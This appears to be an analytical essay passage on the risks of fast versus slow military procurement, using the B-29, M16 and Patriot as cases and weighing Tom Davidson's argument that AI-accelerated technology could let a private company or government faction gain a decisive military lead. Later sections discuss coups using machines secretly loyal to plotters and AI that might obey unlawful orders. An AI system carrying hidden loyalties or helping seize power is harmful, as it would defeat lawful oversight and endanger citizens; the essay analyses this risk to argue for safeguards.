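Democracies have this problem too, as the US Army's experience with the Shadow drone showed. But an American officer can publish an article calling that programme a wasted decade, and GAO, inspectors general and journalists can expose failures commanders would rather hide. China has no comparable public auditor of its army, and an officer who criticises one of Xi's favoured projects takes a much greater risk. Secret inspections may catch some faults, though the corruption cases suggest they missed a lot for years.

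This difference also distorts comparisons between the two countries and may make China look faster than it is. Much of the evidence that the Pentagon is slow comes from American auditors, while outsiders have to judge the PLA from its requests, contracts and displays.

If the United States keeps cutting its operational testing office, it could lose its advantage in honest reporting by its own choice.

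## What goes wrong when a shortcut works

A government that rushes a new weapon to its forces may find that nobody yet understands how the weapon fails. American forces had this problem with the B-29 bomber, the M16 rifle and the Patriot air defence system, though haste was not the main cause in every case. Moving slowly is also dangerous, because if technology advances quickly, a company or a faction within the government might get the best weapons before the official forces do.

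### The bomber and the rifle

The US Army ordered more than 1,600 B-29s before the first one flew in September 1942. It wanted a bomber that could reach Japan, so factories prepared for production while engineers were still testing prototypes. The new Wright engines overheated, and their crankcases contained magnesium, which burns fiercely. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle, killing all eleven people on board and about twenty on the ground.

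The Army kept building B-29s. By the end of 1943 it had almost 100, but only about 15 could fly, and mechanics in Kansas spent part of the next spring reworking the rest. The bomber flew its first combat mission in June 1944. By one common count, the United States lost 414 B-29s in the campaign against Japan, only 147 of them to Japanese guns and fighters. The other 267 include accidents of every kind, so engine trouble did not cause all of them. Engineers improved the flow of air and oil during the war, but a lasting fix required a different engine, which came with the B-50 when it entered service in 1948, five years after the Seattle crash.

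The gamble is still defensible. The B-29 entered combat within 21 months of its first flight, and it would probably have missed the war if the Army had waited for a reliable engine. Commanders knew about the fires and accepted the risk.

The Army changed the M16's gunpowder after the rifle had done well in early tests. In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pushed the rifle on an Army that preferred its own M14. The following year, the Army approved a different powder because the maker of the original could not mass-produce it to the Army's specification. The new powder made the rifle fire faster than its designers had intended and left more residue inside. The Army let the manufacturer, Colt, test finished rifles with the old powder but sent cartridges with the new powder to Vietnam.

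Spent cases stuck in the chamber, and soldiers there had to knock them out with a cleaning rod in the middle of a firefight. Many had no rod, because they had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Officials blamed poor maintenance. In October 1967 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition came close to criminal negligence. By 1968 the Army had slowed the rifle's action, plated the chamber with chrome and issued cleaning kits. This was about four years after it changed the powder and two years after complaints became common.

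An AI model that its supplier updates every few weeks has the M16's weakness, because the test results may come from a version no longer in use. Repeating the full set of tests by hand after every update would be slow, but AI could do much of the work.

### Patriot's known faults

The Patriot air-defense system had been in service for nineteen years when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. In its automatic mode, the computer picks targets and fires unless a person stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none did any damage. But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft.

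On 23 March a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and killed both of the crew. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any shot. This precaution failed on 2 April (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

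According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. The equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that these failures had never led to a proper fix.

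The people who might have caught the errors were poorly prepared, and the Army had taught them to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft. The Register (2004) quotes the British defence ministry's finding that the troops were inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

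The Air Force immediately sidelined Patriot by withdrawing its crews' authority to fire without Air Force permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added checks on the decision to fire and taught crews to question the computer's output. But in 2017, almost fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that many of the deficiencies remained and that tests of new software still produced similar incidents.

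Even good testers would struggle to measure errors this rare. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in roughly 20,000. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was lower than that, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a shootdown. Only a simulation could provide that many, and somebody would have to check the simulation against real flights.

Kane and Chaudhry use Patriot as a warning against fielding AI models within 30 days, but they note that it was a mature system with decades of testing. That makes it weak evidence against haste. Ding blames a rigid acquisition process in which soldiers try the software near the end, when redesigning it costs too much. He also describes a 1991 case in which delay was the problem. A Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because a timing error had grown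 while the battery's computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix, but the upgrade had not been a priority.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding recommends short development cycles in which soldiers try each version and engineers change it. He cites one study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 percent of decisions affecting safety were made at the concept stage, long before any final test. If he is right, this kind of shortcut could make software safer as well as faster to develop. AGI would be well suited to such cycles, since it could rewrite a program overnight after soldiers complained.

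### When is it right to skip a test?

Steckler points out that for a nation fighting for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. Ukraine's practice of testing cheap drones at the front fits this reasoning, because a bad batch costs little and its users discover the faults within days.

The Switchblade cost far more, so it was a worse candidate for light testing. Steckler attributes its trouble with jamming in Ukraine to limits in its initial testing. Some cheap weapons also need thorough testing. A cheap drone that chose its own targets, for example, might attack the soldiers who launched it. Skipping a test is reasonable when a failure would destroy little besides the weapon and users would notice the failure soon enough to stop using it.

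An AGI planning tool would meet neither condition, since its mistakes could be both deadly and hard to recognise. A fault could also appear everywhere at once, because a thousand copies of one model may make the same error on the same day, while human planners make different ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that machine-learning systems can give confident wrong answers in conditions unlike their training data. Its example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly in Germany or Russia. AGI should cope better with new places, but a force could not know how much better without trying it there.

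A safer shortcut would be to run the tool alongside human staff in a few headquarters and compare their plans before anyone relied on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants suppliers to document a system's known failures before they win a contract. This would help with faults like Patriot's only if the documentation reached the crews.

Someone inspecting an AI programme could look for warning signs such as a bulk order placed before the first trial, tests on a different version from the one in use, a training course that leaves out known faults, and officials who blame the users when something breaks.

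### An army for $10 billion

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy, is more worried about an army that adopts new technology too slowly. In a post titled *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, he supposes that AI makes technology advance 30 times faster than in recent history. A three-year procurement delay would then leave an army behind by 90 years of progress at the earlier pace, which he rounds to 100.

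Davidson thinks weapons 30 to 100 years more advanced might defeat American forces at a hundredth of the cost. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military, so $10 billion might be enough. The buyer could be a private company or a government clique that bypassed normal procurement. Only the military has legitimate authority to buy such weapons, and it would be too slow to buy them first.

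OpenAI has made a similar calculation about submarines. If AI made undersea sensing research ten times faster from 2030, each decade would bring a century of progress, and the navy's planned nuclear-armed submarines might become easy to find long before they are due to retire.

Davidson's multiplication is correct, but the hundredfold saving is a guess. Today, $10 billion would buy roughly 100 F-35 fighters. They could shoot down any air force of the 1920s, but they would run out of missiles long before they had destroyed a large army, and they could not hold a city. Comparing $10 billion with $1 trillion also makes the faction's task look too easy, because most of the $1 trillion pays for people, fuel and upkeep. The Pentagon spends a little over a third of it on developing and buying equipment, so $10 billion is closer to 3 percent of the comparable spending.

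The scenario assumes that AGI progresses as fast as AI-risk researchers expect, while the army changes as slowly as the sceptics expect. If AGI progressed slowly, no faction could get far ahead, and if the army changed quickly, it would keep up.

### Could a faction really get ahead?

A faction would have delays of its own, so the army's delay alone does not determine the gap:

**Faction's lead = speed of progress × (army's delay − faction's delay)**

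The earlier estimates of how long adoption would take with AI doing the desk work give a rough idea of the result. Suppose the faction ignores every rule and needs nobody's consent, but spends as long as the army on desk work, construction and trials.

| | Planning tool | Drone force |
|---|---|---|
| Army's delay, rules in force (months) | 13.2 | 46.5 |
| Faction's delay (months) | 4.2 | 35.5 |
| Lead if progress is 30 times faster (years) | 22.5 | 27.5 |
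| Lead if progress is 10 times faster (years) | 7.5 | 9.2 |

These leads are much shorter than a century, but a faction with weapons more than 20 years ahead would still be alarming. The estimates are partly guesses, and they may not hold if technology advances 30 times faster.

They also depend on what "progress" means. If AI produces 30 years of designs in one year, the faction still needs a factory to build them. If it produces 30 years of working machines in one year, construction and trials must have become much faster too, and the army could use the same methods. Davidson's argument is most convincing if the faction controls those methods and keeps them from the government.

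A faction could skip official tests, but it would still need to know whether its weapons work. An army can survive a bad year with a new weapon, as the Army Air Forces did with the B-29. Plotters may get only one attempt, so their weapons need to work the first time, and large trials would be hard to hide. A very large technological lead might make up for some unreliability.

Money would be fairly easy to hide in a leading AI company, which can spend more than $10 billion on data centres. Factories, explosives and test flights would be harder to hide. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from most of its workers, but it had wartime censorship and the government's help, and Soviet spies still found out. If robots did the work, fewer people could leak the secret. The danger is greatest with software, such as tools for breaking into military networks, because a small group could develop it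 in an ordinary data centre.

A faction inside the government could hide a project better than a company could, because it could classify it and order factories to cooperate. The faction might look much like a lawful separate project office. One sign of a faction would be that nobody outside the executive knows what the office is building, whereas a few leaders of Congress eventually knew about the atomic bomb. Other signs would be purchases that never reach an official force and the removal of lawyers and auditors who could ask about them.

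### Davidson's remedies

Davidson's first suggestion is to make official procurement much faster, probably by automating it, so that the lawful forces stay ahead. He acknowledges that many people in AI safety would instinctively rather delay the military use of AI. In the example above, waiving the rules would cut the faction's lead in drones from 27.5 years to 20, and in planning software from 22.5 years to 12.5. All of the remaining lead is time that officials and soldiers take to consent. Eliminating it would mean doing without their consent or getting it while other work continued.

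He also suggests delaying rapid technological progress until procurement is both very fast and safe. Slowing progress from 30 times the historical rate to 10 times would cut the faction's lead by two-thirds. But a state that slowed down alone to protect itself from domestic plotters might fall behind a foreign rival, so the delay would require either an agreement between the leading states or a large lead over other states.

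His last suggestion is better monitoring to catch anyone secretly building military technology. Inspectors could watch for a drone force by tracking factories and shipments of explosives. Software would be much harder to monitor, and inspectors would need protection from the executive if the suspects worked for it.

### The people who can refuse

The main objection to automated procurement is that it removes people who could refuse an unlawful order. Davidson himself stresses this danger when he discusses soldiers. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview about how a small group could use AI to seize power, he says that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same. A president who wanted to stay in power illegally would therefore get little help from them. If robots replaced soldiers, current law might allow manufacturers to program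 the robots simply to obey the president.

Procurement officials see plans for weapons that could be used in a coup before those weapons are built. A contracting officer might notice a requirement that 10,000 armed drones take orders from one office, and could refuse to sign the contract or alert Congress. An AI that wrote the requirement, awarded the contract and approved the tests might do none of this unless someone had designed it to.

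Human refusal is an unreliable check, however. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. According to War on the Rocks, Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, kept the massacre from being worse by landing several times to help the villagers and defying the officer in charge. Most of the soldiers on the ground did not resist. American courts also presume that military orders are lawful, and soldiers may disobey only those that are clearly unlawful, according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026).

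People also need time to think before they can refuse. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,700 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If it is accurate, the reviewers provided very little of the check they were supposed to provide.

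An AI might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened or obedient soldier, if its makers trained it to and nobody secretly changed it. But weapons that only refused to take part in a coup would not be enough to stop one. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing. He draws on the scholar Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed when the armed forces come to expect them to. A minority that seizes the main buildings and meets no resistance can create that expectation.

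A faster official system could therefore help plotters if it delivered thousands of machines before anyone checked whose orders they would obey. Taking over the state's own drones might be much cheaper than building a rival force. Independent testers could look for hidden loyalties as well as ordinary faults, which is another reason to regret the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

A government could automate the drafting and still reserve a few decisions for people in different institutions, such as who may command the weapons, who may update them and how many one headquarters may control. For a drone force, this need not add much time, because officials could debate these decisions during the years it would take to build the factories. A planning tool doesn't require factories, so every week of debate would delay its use.
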